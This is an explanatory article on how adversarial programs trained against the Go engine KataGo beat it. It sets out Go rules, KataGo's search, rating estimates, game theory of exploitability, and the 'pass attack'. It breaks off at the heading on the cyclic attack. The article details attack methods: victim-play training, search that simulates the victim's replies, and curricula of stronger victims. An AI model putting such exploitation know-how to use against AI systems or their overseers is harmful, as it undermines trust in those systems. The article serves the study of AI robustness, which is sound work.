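# How simple strategies beat superhuman Go programs, and what this shows about hidden weaknesses in capable AI

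## Go, KataGo and what "superhuman" measures

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, and at ordinary settings it plays far better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet they lose to human amateurs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) traced the wins to blunders their programs provoked, especially the loss of large rings of stones.

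### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Stones don't move once placed. The empty points directly above, below, left and right of a stone are its liberties. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a connected group and share their liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and immediately removes all its stones from the board. If a player's move leaves stones of both colours without liberties, the opponent's stones come off first.

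That last detail is why groups need eyes. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. Suppose a white group has one eye and Black has filled all its other liberties. Black can then play into the eye and capture the group, because the new stone takes White's last liberty even though it has none of its own. With two separate eyes, White is safe because Black cannot fill both in one turn, and a black stone in one captures nothing while the other is still a liberty. Players call such a group alive. A group that the opponent can capture whatever its owner does is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. The rules page of KataGo (2021) uses a stricter term, pass-alive, for a group that would survive even if the opponent moved repeatedly while its owner passed.

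The same rules apply to a ring of stones. The diagram below shows part of the middle of a larger board, with X for Black and O for White.

```
.  X  X  X  X  .
X  O  O  O  O  X
X  O  X  a  O  X
X  O  O  O  O  X
.  X  X  X  X  .
```

White's ten stones form a ring around one black stone and the empty point *a*. Black holds every point along the outside, so *a* is White's last liberty. If Black plays there, Black captures all ten white stones. If White plays there first, White captures the black stone but has only one eye, and Black plays into it and captures eleven stones. To survive, White needed to make a second eye or break through the black wall earlier. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows the full-sized version, in which the attacker places a group, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring.

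Go also bans repetition. The ban usually applies where each side could otherwise capture and recapture a single stone forever. Under American Go Association rules (1991), the player who has just lost the stone must play elsewhere or pass before recapturing.

A player may pass at any turn, and two passes in a row end the game. Scoring then depends on the rule set. Human players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The logical rules that Tromp and Taylor (2014) set out in *The game of Go* need no such agreement, which suits computers. Each side scores the points its stones occupy plus the empty points that only its own stones border. Every stone still on the board counts, so an uncaptured dead stone can prevent its opponent from scoring a whole territory. Wang and colleagues used these rules with one amendment, the removal of enemy stones inside pass-alive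 groups, and gave White 6.5 extra points for moving second. KataGo had trained on variants of the same rules, and the researchers configured it to play by them.

When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and may place from two to nine handicap stones before White's first move.

### How KataGo picks a move

David J. Wu of the trading firm Jane Street described KataGo's design in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search.

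The network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers (about 47 million in the 2022 version) that training sets. Its inputs include the position, the last few moves, the rules in force, and even which stones have one, two or three liberties. Two of its outputs matter for play. The policy gives each possible move a probability, in effect a guess at what a good player would do, and the value estimates the chance of winning. Other outputs, such as a prediction of who will own each point at the end, make training faster.

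The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each pass through the tree, called a playout, starts from the current position and walks downwards. At every step it takes the move *m* with the highest value of

$$v_m + k\,p_m\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_m}$$

Here $v_m$ is the average value, for the player to move, of the positions already examined after that move. $p_m$ is the policy's probability for the move, and $n_m$ is the number of earlier playouts that went through it. $n$ is the sum of these counts over all available moves, and the constant $k$ was 1.1 in Wu's run. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but few playouts.

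The network strongly steers the search. After 100 playouts, an untried move with a policy probability of 0.3 has a bonus of 1.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.3. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.011. The search will eventually try the second move, but it may need a very large number of playouts first.

When a walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds it to the tree and updates the averages above it. The number of visits is how many positions the search can examine per move. Once it has used them up, KataGo favours the move that the most playouts went through. With one visit, there is no search and the program plays directly from the policy. More visits can correct the network's mistakes, but the corrections rely on the same network's evaluations of later positions, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game.

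KataGo learns by self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did. It starts from random moves and uses no human games. Training pushes the policy towards the moves that the search favoured, and the value towards the actual results of the games. A better network improves the search, which then supplies the next round of targets. To find moves that the network would otherwise overlook, Wu replaced a quarter of the policy's weight with random noise at the start of a full search.

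Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting program won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a strong program from Facebook, with equal search on both sides. Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network, their main target, took at least 15,881 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day on a single V100 graphics processor) and about 57 million games to train. By November 2026 the volunteers' run alone had passed 106 million games, according to KataGo's training site, and self-play had moved to transformers, the type of network that language models use.

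### What supports the word "superhuman"

Go players measure strength in Elo ratings, which turn results into points. If one player leads another by *d* points, the expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. The website goratings.org rates human professionals this way. Wang and colleagues placed the 2022 network on the same scale indirectly, through a chain of comparisons.

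The chain starts with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30 when it searched 80,000 positions per move. The researchers assumed that it would beat the best living player at least 90% of the time, which puts it about 400 points above that player's rating of 3,845. Twenty straight wins are slightly weak evidence for this, since statistically they support a win rate of only about 83% or more. The researchers added 150 points for a later version of ELF OpenGo and assumed that Wu's original KataGo network was about as strong as that version. The 2022 network, playing without search, then won 27 of 3,200 games against the original network at 1,600 visits. These results give the 2022 network without search a rating of about 2,738, the level of a weak professional.

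A second estimate came from KGS, an online Go server, where a nearly identical network played without search. It ranked among players in Europe's top 100. This ranking is rough because play on KGS is casual, some users may cheat with programs, and people can play a bot repeatedly until they learn its habits. Still, the two estimates roughly agree. The paper's main text calls the network without search competitive with top professionals, but neither estimate supports that.

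Search makes the program far stronger than this. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by part of the same team, extended the estimates to later networks and put the superhuman threshold for the December 2023 network at about 64 visits.

| Player | Visits per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | 1 (no search) | 2,738 |
| 2022 network | 8 | 3,063 |
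| Highest human rating on record, May 2024 | – | 3,877 |
| December 2023 network | 64 | 3,951 |
| 2022 network | 512 | 4,500 |
| 2022 network | 4,096 | about 5,124 |

The last figure is based on a comparison by Tseng and colleagues, who rated another network at 5,017 and found it 107 points weaker than the 2022 network. The 2022 network's rating is therefore almost 1,250 points above the human record. If the scale held across a gap that large, the best human player in history would win fewer than one game in a thousand against it.

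It may not hold exactly, because the upper part of the scale comes from KataGo networks playing one another, and KataGo's training site warns that its own ratings may be somewhat inflated for that reason. In one direct check, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate program, estimated its rating at 3,848 and paid two professionals to play it. The program won two games and lost one, after it misplayed a notoriously difficult opening sequence. Three games are too few to establish a rating, but the results are consistent with the estimate. More recent evidence comes from July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap and became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

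So the exact threshold is uncertain, and could plausibly be 64 visits or 200. This hardly matters at 4,096 visits, because the estimate would have to be off by more than 1,200 points for a human to match KataGo, and its developers estimate that doubling the speed adds only 150 to 250 points.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the whole calculation assumes a player who beats strong players will also beat weaker ones. Their own programs violate this assumption. Winning 97% of games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits would earn the programs a rating of roughly 5,700, but their losses to amateurs put them below almost every player on the professional list.

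### Average case and worst case

An Elo rating is a kind of average. It summarises results against the opponents that a player happened to meet, and for KataGo these are mostly other versions of KataGo. Average-case performance in general means how well a system does against its usual opponents, or on its usual inputs. Worst-case performance means how badly it does against the most damaging ones. In symbols, let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the expected result of strategy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and let $D$ be the usual mix of opponents. Then the two quantities are

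$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}\,[u(\pi,\sigma)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\sigma}\,u(\pi,\sigma)$$

The minimum can never exceed the average, but the definitions don't limit how far below it can be. Training can raise the average a lot without changing the minimum if the opponents that do the most damage are rare or absent in $D$.

Wang and colleagues chose Go because the gap should be small. Every opponent is trying to win, so a program that has played millions of games has already faced a lot of hostile play. Tseng and colleagues add that the attacker has few options. It can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can alter thousands of pixels. In principle, a Go program also doesn't have to play worse to become harder to exploit, since perfect play would be best against everyone.

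No one thought KataGo was perfect. Husna and Müller (2024) studied the gap between superhuman and perfect play by testing it on endgame puzzles for which a solver can compute the best moves exactly. An earlier example had suggested that the skill of Go programs was also uneven. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a famous Go problem that modern programs all failed. According to the post, self-play on ordinary games makes a program very good at ordinary games. KataGo's developer then trained the program on that one problem for a week to see whether it could learn it. Failing such a notoriously hard problem is easy to forgive, but even an amateur can see the capture of a surrounded ring coming.

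This combination of superhuman skill and failures on things that people find easy is called jagged competence. The image goes back to a 2023 experiment with management consultants who used GPT-4, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier". They meant that an AI may be able to do only one of two tasks that look equally hard to a person.

Jaggedness causes the most difficulty for an overseer, a person or system that must judge whether to trust an AI's output. Someone who knows that KataGo is rated above 5,000 can reasonably conclude that its next move is better than any they would find themselves, but they can't tell from the rating in which positions that is false.

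## What game theory says about programs trained against themselves

Game theorists had exact definitions of the worst case, and theorems about learning from repeated play, decades before anyone attacked KataGo. Researchers can use these to draw some conclusions about such a program without playing against it. But the theory doesn't settle how easy the program should be to beat, and researchers had reasons to expect it to be either easy or hard.

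### Value and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. Go is such a game if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. A strategy is a plan for every possible situation, and it may include random choices. Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ again be the expected result of strategy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$.

Imagine that a player has to announce a strategy, after which the opponent picks the most damaging reply. The best result that the player can secure is

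$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,u(\pi,\sigma)$$

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the number stays the same if the opponent has to announce first. It is called the minimax value of the game. The exploitability of a strategy is how much the best possible opponent gains against it beyond this value:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma}\,u(\pi,\sigma)$$

The reply that achieves the minimum is a best response. If neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game both have an exploitability of zero. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the shortfall over both roles in games where the two sides have different roles, as Black and White do in Go.

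Rock-paper-scissors makes a convenient example. A win pays +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the value is 0 because the rules treat both players alike. Suppose a player always chooses rock, against a field of opponents who choose scissors 80% of the time, paper 10% and rock 10%. The player's average result per game is

$$0.8\times 1 + 0.1\times(-1) + 0.1\times 0 = 0.7$$

But an opponent who always chooses paper beats this player every time. The worst case is therefore −1, the lowest result the game allows, and the exploitability is 1. If the whole field switched to scissors, the player's average would rise to 1, but the worst case would still be −1.

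Rock is also the best choice against the original field, since paper would average −0.7 and scissors 0. A program that learned only from these opponents would end up as exploitable as possible. Choosing each option a third of the time is completely safe, but it averages 0 against this field and every other.

### Why self-play should approach safe play

Self-play can help fix a program's weaknesses because its opponents change as it does. If one copy always plays rock, the other can learn to play paper. But a player who only learns the best reply to the latest strategy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving.

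In 1951 George W. Brown proposed a procedure called fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's entire record so far. The same year, Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, the exploitability of each player's average strategy approaches zero as the rounds go on.

Yuanhao Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the sequence for rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. The runs get longer because each new move changes a long record less than a short one. After nine rounds the record is one rock, three papers and five scissors, and the best reply to that mixture (rock) earns 2/9,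 or about 0.22 a round. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the best reply earns only 0.02. At the end of each full cycle, after $t$ rounds, the exploitability of the record is

$$\frac{2}{3\sqrt{t}}$$

Only the record becomes safe, though. After round 900 both players choose rock 61 times in a row, and an opponent who knew this could win all 61 rounds with paper. A player that kept only the latest strategy would be no safer than it was at the start.

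Larger games need a version that doesn't require perfect replies. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, adapted the procedure to games with many successive moves, using results by earlier researchers that allow for approximation. Leaving out a term for random disturbances, each player's average strategy $\bar\pi$ changes from round to round by

$$\bar\pi_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_{t+1})\,\bar\pi_t + \alpha_{t+1}\,b_{t+1}$$

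Here $b_{t+1}$ is a reply to the opponent's average strategy that falls short of the best reply by at most $\varepsilon_{t+1}$, and $\alpha_{t+1}$ is the weight it receives. Brown's procedure is the case where $\alpha_t = 1/t$ and every reply is a best reply. The average strategies still converge if the shortfall $\varepsilon$ and the weights both shrink to zero, with the weights shrinking slowly enough that their sum is infinite. If the sum were finite, the earliest strategies would never lose their influence.

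Heinrich and his co-authors proposed two ways to do this. One performs a calculation at every state of the game in every round, which is infeasible for Go. The other learns from sampled games, but the players' replies keep approaching the best ones only if the players explore enough of the game.

Even when all the conditions hold, convergence can be extremely slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error always shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Yuanhao Wang disproved this with a game that has ten options per player, where the error shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then constructed a game for every whole number $k \geq 2$ in which the error shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$, proving that there is no general limit to how slow convergence can be. Their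 game for $k=8$ has 76 options per player, and reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds.

The result means that the convergence theorem alone is no reason to expect a training run of realistic length to end up near safe play. However, these games are difficult by design, and the result doesn't show that Go resembles them.

### Cycles and unexplored positions

KataGo's training differs from the idealised procedure in every respect that matters to the proof. In the usual form of self-play, a program trains against its current version rather than an average of all its versions so far. KataGo's search improves on the moves its network first suggests, but the improved moves may still be far from best responses. Training also cannot cover the whole game. Go has roughly 10^170 decision points, according to Timbers and colleagues, while the 57 million games used to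 train the 2022 network contain about 10^10 positions.

Self-play nevertheless works extremely well in Go. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, spelled out the assumption behind it, which is that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the versions before that. This is true in a transitive game, where every player has some rating $f$ and only the difference counts:

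$$u(\pi,\sigma) = f(\pi) - f(\sigma)$$

Elo ratings cannot represent non-transitivity, the pattern in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the games they studied split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each player's gains against some opponents exactly cancel its losses against others. A program can therefore keep beating its latest version while getting worse against opponents it used to beat. In experiments with two highly cyclic games about dividing up resources, the final program from self-play did worse than the groups of players that three other training methods produced.

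They also warned that a player who seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Someone who had seen only rock and paper, and didn't know about scissors, would reasonably conclude that paper was the better strategy. A long list of KataGo networks, each stronger than the last, may also be part of such a cycle.

Besides cycling, a program can have a weakness that its training games never touch. Suppose the network wrongly evaluates a certain plan as losing. Both players in a self-play game use that network, so neither tries the plan, and no result ever corrects the mistake. The random noise that KataGo adds during training helps when the overlooked idea is a single strong move, but much less when it is a plan that works only after many moves. If a plan needs ten particular moves and each has a 1% chance of occurring, all ten will occur in about one in 10^20 games.

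### The case for expecting Go to be safe

None of this shows that such problems are serious in Go. Balduzzi and colleagues note that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, and Go has neither. Self-play also gives a program plenty of practice against an opponent that is trying to win, and some researchers still expect this to remove its faults. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, including Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, who had helped to beat KataGo, wrote that self-play in zero-sum games will "naturally lead to iterative improvement and robustification".

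Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) make the most developed argument on this side in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They start from what makes a game worth playing. People want to improve and beat those who practise less, so skill has to count for a lot. People also want a variety of styles, some of which counter others. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that this variety matters most at low and middling levels and fades as players approach perfect play.

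One picture of a game's strategies is an upright spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents the extent of non-transitive cycles at that strength, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Near the bottom are the few strategies that lose to almost everything. The wide middle is full of cycles, and the narrow tip holds the strongest strategies, where the better player nearly always wins. If this is right, a program needs varied training opponents while it is weak, but needs less variety as it improves.

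"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies at middle levels of skill, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player begins by placing stones only on their own half of the board. The order in which they fill the 180 points there can carry about 1,000 bits, enough for each strategy to transmit an identification number. Both players then consult a table of who is supposed to beat whom, and the one listed as the loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle.

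No sensible person plays like this, and the paper describes these strategies as very weak. At the top of the game, by contrast, it predicts little non-transitivity and a reliable order of strength. Wang and colleagues observe that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should then be mostly transitive, so a player who loses to amateurs should have practically no chance against it. The programs that beat KataGo but lose to amateurs are a direct counterexample.

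The evidence for the narrow tip was weaker than the proof about the middle. Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on nine games, but they included Go only on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. For each board game, they used standard search methods to generate about 1,000 players that searched by different amounts, including some that tried to lose. As predicted, the groups of strategies that beat each other in cycles were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the top. But the sample included no player trained solely to beat one particular opponent, which is the kind most likely to reveal a hidden cycle.

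Great strength doesn't rule out cycles in principle either. Take a superhuman Go program and change it so that it resigns whenever its opponent opens with a particular absurd sequence of ten moves. Its rating would stay the same, because no ordinary opponent would play that sequence, yet a beginner who knew it would win every game. So the spinning top can describe the strong programs that training tends to produce, but it can't hold for every strong program. Czarnecki and colleagues raised a related concern. They noted that learning algorithms sometimes find very weak strategies that beat a given opponent, and suggested that cycles may be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people.

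### What an adversary can measure

Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the best response, which means working through the whole game tree. This is feasible in small games but not in Go. A researcher can instead hold the program fixed and train an adversary against it. The fixed program then behaves like part of the environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) can search for a good response.

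For any adversary $\sigma'$ that this produces,

$$v^* - u(\pi,\sigma') \;\le\; \text{expl}(\pi)$$

because the best response does at least as much damage as $\sigma'$ does. Take a match in which the players have each colour equally often. The half point in White's compensation rules out draws, so one colour must win under perfect play, and the value averaged over both colours is 0. An adversary that wins 97% of the games holds its victim to an average of 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94. The victim's exploitability is then at least 0.94, out of a possible 1.

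A failed attack is much harder to interpret. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against their own chess program and found no way to exploit its later versions. Yet the program was weak by the standards of chess engines and could not beat Stockfish, a leading engine, above level 5. The researchers think their adversary had nothing to learn from because it never won a game early on. Someone who saw only the failed attack might have concluded that the program was very strong.

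In Go, even a program's exact exploitability would reveal little. If a program is imperfect and always plays the same move in the same position, some sequence of moves beats it even when it has the colour that should win. When it has the other colour, a perfect opponent beats it anyway. Its exploitability is therefore exactly 1, the same as that of a program that resigns on the first move. (Random variation in its moves can lower the figure somewhat.) Timbers and colleagues make the same point about a strong chess player who loses only to one clever line. They propose measuring how hard it is to learn to exploit a program, for instance by how much training the adversary needs.

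KataGo was certain to have flaws even before anyone attacked it, because perfect play on a full board is far out of reach. Wang and colleagues expected that these flaws might be very hard to find, because self-play should already have exposed the easy ones. Finding one might have taken a tiny fraction of the computation used to train KataGo, or it might have taken more than all of it, in which case the attacker would probably just have built a stronger Go program. A winning plan might have been simple enough for a person to learn, or it might have been a long sequence that stopped working as soon as KataGo changed a single move.

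## Experiments that trained players to beat KataGo

The search for such a plan began with a position that Michael Dennis composed by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two. Otherwise, Black connects any two. Once all the columns are connected, Black captures a large white group. When KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost as Black 40% of the time. But KataGo might never let a real game reach this position, so the result doesn't show that an opponent could exploit the weakness. Wang and colleagues, including Dennis, set out to train a player that could beat KataGo from an empty board.

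The KataGo experiments adapted a method that Gleave, Dennis and others had published in 2020 and applied it to a much harder target. The programs attacked in the earlier experiments controlled simulated robots and performed well below human level, so it was possible that only weak programs were vulnerable.

### What the attacker could do

Under the experiments' threat model, the term security researchers use for what an attacker can and cannot do, the adversary could only play moves as an ordinary player would and could not tamper with the victim's inputs. Another attack on KataGo from the same year inserted two chosen moves into the record of past moves that the network receives. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone able to force moves on an opponent has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

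The attacker also had gray-box access: it could run the victim's network on any position and read the outputs, but could not see the network's weights (its adjustable numbers). The victim was fixed, so it did not learn from its losses. Anyone who can run their own copy of a Go program is in roughly this situation. Still, assuming a fixed victim favors the attacker. In a Reddit discussion of the first results, started by xutw21, Gleave accepted that a system that kept learning might not lose to the same attack twice.

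A high win rate under these conditions would not be enough to show that KataGo had a specific weakness, because anyone can beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer. The team therefore tracked the adversary's training time as well as its wins. But even a win after little training might only reflect a much more efficient way to train Go programs, which would produce a better player. Wang and colleagues would have called that an advance in computer Go and hesitated to call it an attack.

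If a weak player can beat an adversary that beats KataGo, general skill cannot explain the adversary's wins, because the three players form a non-transitive cycle. Both of the team's adversaries lost to a novice. Their networks were also small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the 2022 KataGo network, and a single evaluation took about one forty-eighth of the computation.

### Victim-play and the adversary's search

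In self-play, a program plays against itself and learns from both players' turns. Wang and colleagues instead used victim-play, in which the adversary plays against a fixed victim, KataGo, and trains only on positions where it is the adversary's turn. If it had also trained on KataGo's turns, it would have learned to imitate KataGo.

The search needed a bigger change. KataGo's ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for strong replies, as judged by KataGo's own network. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is the same program. But an adversary using this search would reject most traps, because it would find the replies that refute them. It needs to predict how its particular victim would reply.

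The team's main version of the search therefore uses both networks. On the adversary's turns, it uses KataGo's own selection rule, the average value $v_m$ plus the bonus $k\,p_m\sqrt{n}/(1+n_m)$, where $p_m$ comes from the adversary's policy. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network on the position and samples a reply from the resulting policy. The average $v_m$ and the counts $n_m$ and $n$ leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there, which suits the adversary's network because it has trained only on its own turns.

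An invented example shows the difference. The adversary can set a trap or play a solid move. If it sets the trap, the victim's network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a careless reply and 0.1 to the careful one. The values on the right are the adversary's estimated chances of winning.

```
adversary to move
|
+-- trap
|     +-- careless reply  (victim's policy 0.9)   value 0.95
|     +-- careful reply   (victim's policy 0.1)   value 0.05
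|
+-- solid move
      +-- only reply      (victim's policy 1.0)   value 0.30
```

Suppose the search has already examined ten positions after the trap and ten after the solid move, counting only those where the adversary is to move, and that all positions after the same reply have the same value. If the search draws replies from the victim's policy, about nine of the ten positions after the trap follow the careless reply. Their average value is

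$$\frac{9\times 0.95 + 1\times 0.05}{10} = 0.86$$

An ordinary search would soon concentrate on the careful reply. If nine of the ten positions follow that reply instead, the average is only 0.14. Suppose the adversary's policy gives the trap a probability of 0.1 and the solid move 0.9, and $k$ is 1.1, as in KataGo's original run. With $n = 20$, the bonus is about 0.04 for the trap and 0.40 for the solid move.

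| Type of search | Trap | Solid move | Next playout follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18 | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 | solid move |
| Adversarial | 0.86 + 0.04 = 0.90 | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 | trap |

The policy then learns from the moves the search favoured, as in KataGo's own training, so it will come to suggest the trap even if it gave the trap little weight at first.

Sampling moves from the victim's policy models a victim without search almost perfectly. KataGo also averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board, but a version of the adversary's search that copied this needed up to eight times as much computation and did no better. The model is wrong for a victim with search, because it predicts the network's first suggestion and leaves out any correction the search would make.

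A recursive variant fixes this by running the victim's entire search at each of the victim's turns in the adversary's tree. This takes far more computation. If the adversary examines 600 positions and the victim 4,096, one move can take about 2.5 million evaluations (600 × 4,096). The team used this variant mainly to find out how much a correct model of the victim would help.

Simulating only part of the victim's search may be worth the extra computation. In 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, the adversary lost nine, and in five of those it made a mistake after reaching a winning position. The team reran those five positions with the recursive search. The adversary found the right move in two of them when it simulated 10 visits of the victim's search, in three with 100 visits, in four with 10,000 and in all five with 100,000. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 evaluations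 to each move, which is small compared with the victim's million. The test was one-sided because the team chose only positions that the adversary's simpler search had got wrong. Still, the adversary could probably do better against heavy search than its published results.

### A random start and stronger and stronger victims

The adversary's network started with random weights. The threat model ruled out copying KataGo's weights, and the team also thought a random start would steer the adversary toward finding weaknesses instead of just becoming a stronger Go player. However, a random network loses almost every game against KataGo, and Timbers and colleagues suspected that this was why their chess adversary had learned nothing. KataGo's extra training targets, such as the final owner of each point, reduced this problem because a network can learn from them even when it loses.

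Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, in which the adversary first plays weak victims and moves on to stronger ones when it wins often enough. They could do this because KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training. The first adversary went through six of these networks, all playing without search, and advanced each time its win rate passed 50%. The second went through 28 stages, starting against a tiny early network and working up to the 2022 network playing without search. The team then kept that network and increased its search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072. In these later stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

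Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method independently and also tried it on Go. Their adversary won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits. Nobody has tested that copy against people, but Wang and colleagues estimate that its strength is somewhere between that of a top-300 player and slightly superhuman. Since the two teams attacked unrelated programs, a programming error in KataGo is unlikely to explain the general result.

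### The pass attack

The first adversary wins in a way that looks absurd to a Go player. It claims one corner of the board, leaves nearly everything else to KataGo and scatters a few weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, but KataGo can't score the empty points in its much larger area because the adversary's stones are still there.

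This pass attack won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the 2022 network playing without search. Training the adversary took about 92,000 games and 20.4 GPU-days, which is 0.13% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated for training KataGo.

The researchers checked that passing caused KataGo's losses. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. After its last move, its network always gave it a winning chance above 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when in fact it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, and it won 98.8%. A neural network can therefore learn to judge such positions correctly, although KataGo's had not learned to do so.

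Much cruder strategies also worked sometimes. The team wrote a program that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as possible, and it won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network playing without search. However, programs like this won mostly because of White's 6.5 extra points, and they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points. Its skill was very specific. As training went on, its win rate against an older, weaker KataGo network fell to around 22%, although a generally strong player would have found the weaker opponent easier.

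### Did the adversary only exploit the scoring rules?

When the first results appeared in November 2022, Go players immediately objected that the adversary had won on a technicality. By human convention, the scattered stones are dead, most of the board is KataGo's territory, and passing is correct. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player, suggested in the Reddit discussion that KataGo might never have had to capture dead stones in training. If so, the attack would have exploited how someone had documented or implemented the rules, rather than a flaw in KataGo's play.

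Gleave replied that KataGo had trained under these rules. Its training games use many rule sets, and the network receives the current one as an input. KataGo's developer estimated that games under these rules made up at least a few percent of the training data and perhaps as much as 20%. Wang and colleagues describe this as the largest share of any rule set. They had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass early for the convenience of human opponents.

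The rules remove some dead stones automatically, but only inside pass-alive groups, which survive even if their owner keeps passing. KataGo's groups in the lost games were not pass-alive, so the same final position would have counted as a loss in its training games. Once Pelrine understood the definition, he agreed that the rules alone did not explain the attack, and he later joined the team as its Go expert. Another critic withdrew the same objection for the same reason in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong.

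KataGo's behaviour with search is further evidence against the objection. With a little search, the program finds that the adversary could pass in reply and win, so it plays on instead of passing. If it had been playing to win under human rules, extra search would have given it no reason to stop passing.

But this also makes the attack less important, because hardly anyone uses KataGo without search. The team's first paper on the subject, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (a 2022 workshop paper), reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo at 64 visits of search, a level it called "near-superhuman". KataGo's developer accepted that the network alone was vulnerable but could not reproduce the failure with even a tiny amount of search. He also objected to the label, since KataGo at 64 visits might be barely superhuman in ordinary positions and much weaker in strange ones.

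The team then repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches. The adversary's win rate dropped from 100% without search to 15% at 8 visits. With the recursive search, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more. These later results should replace the earlier claim. The pass attack exposed an error in KataGo's network, but KataGo's normal search already corrected it.

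### A patch for passing

Wang and colleagues then wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has any legal move outside completely secure territory. The patch also stops KataGo from filling in that territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the patch was meant to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick.

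The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. In 1,000 games against the original, the patched program won 456 when neither side searched and 461 when both used 2,048 visits, a deficit of roughly 30 Elo points. The patch also makes the program tedious to play against, because it keeps playing long after the result is clear.

The patch also created a new weakness. Go has standoffs called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move can be to pass, but the patched program isn't allowed to. In one position that the original wins by 8.5 points, the patched version has to play into the standoff and loses by 25.5. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues started an adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, and it learned to set up this situation. It beat the patched program but lost to the original. Wins against the patched program therefore don't by themselves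 show that the original can be beaten, so the team tested its main adversary against both.

### The cyclic attack

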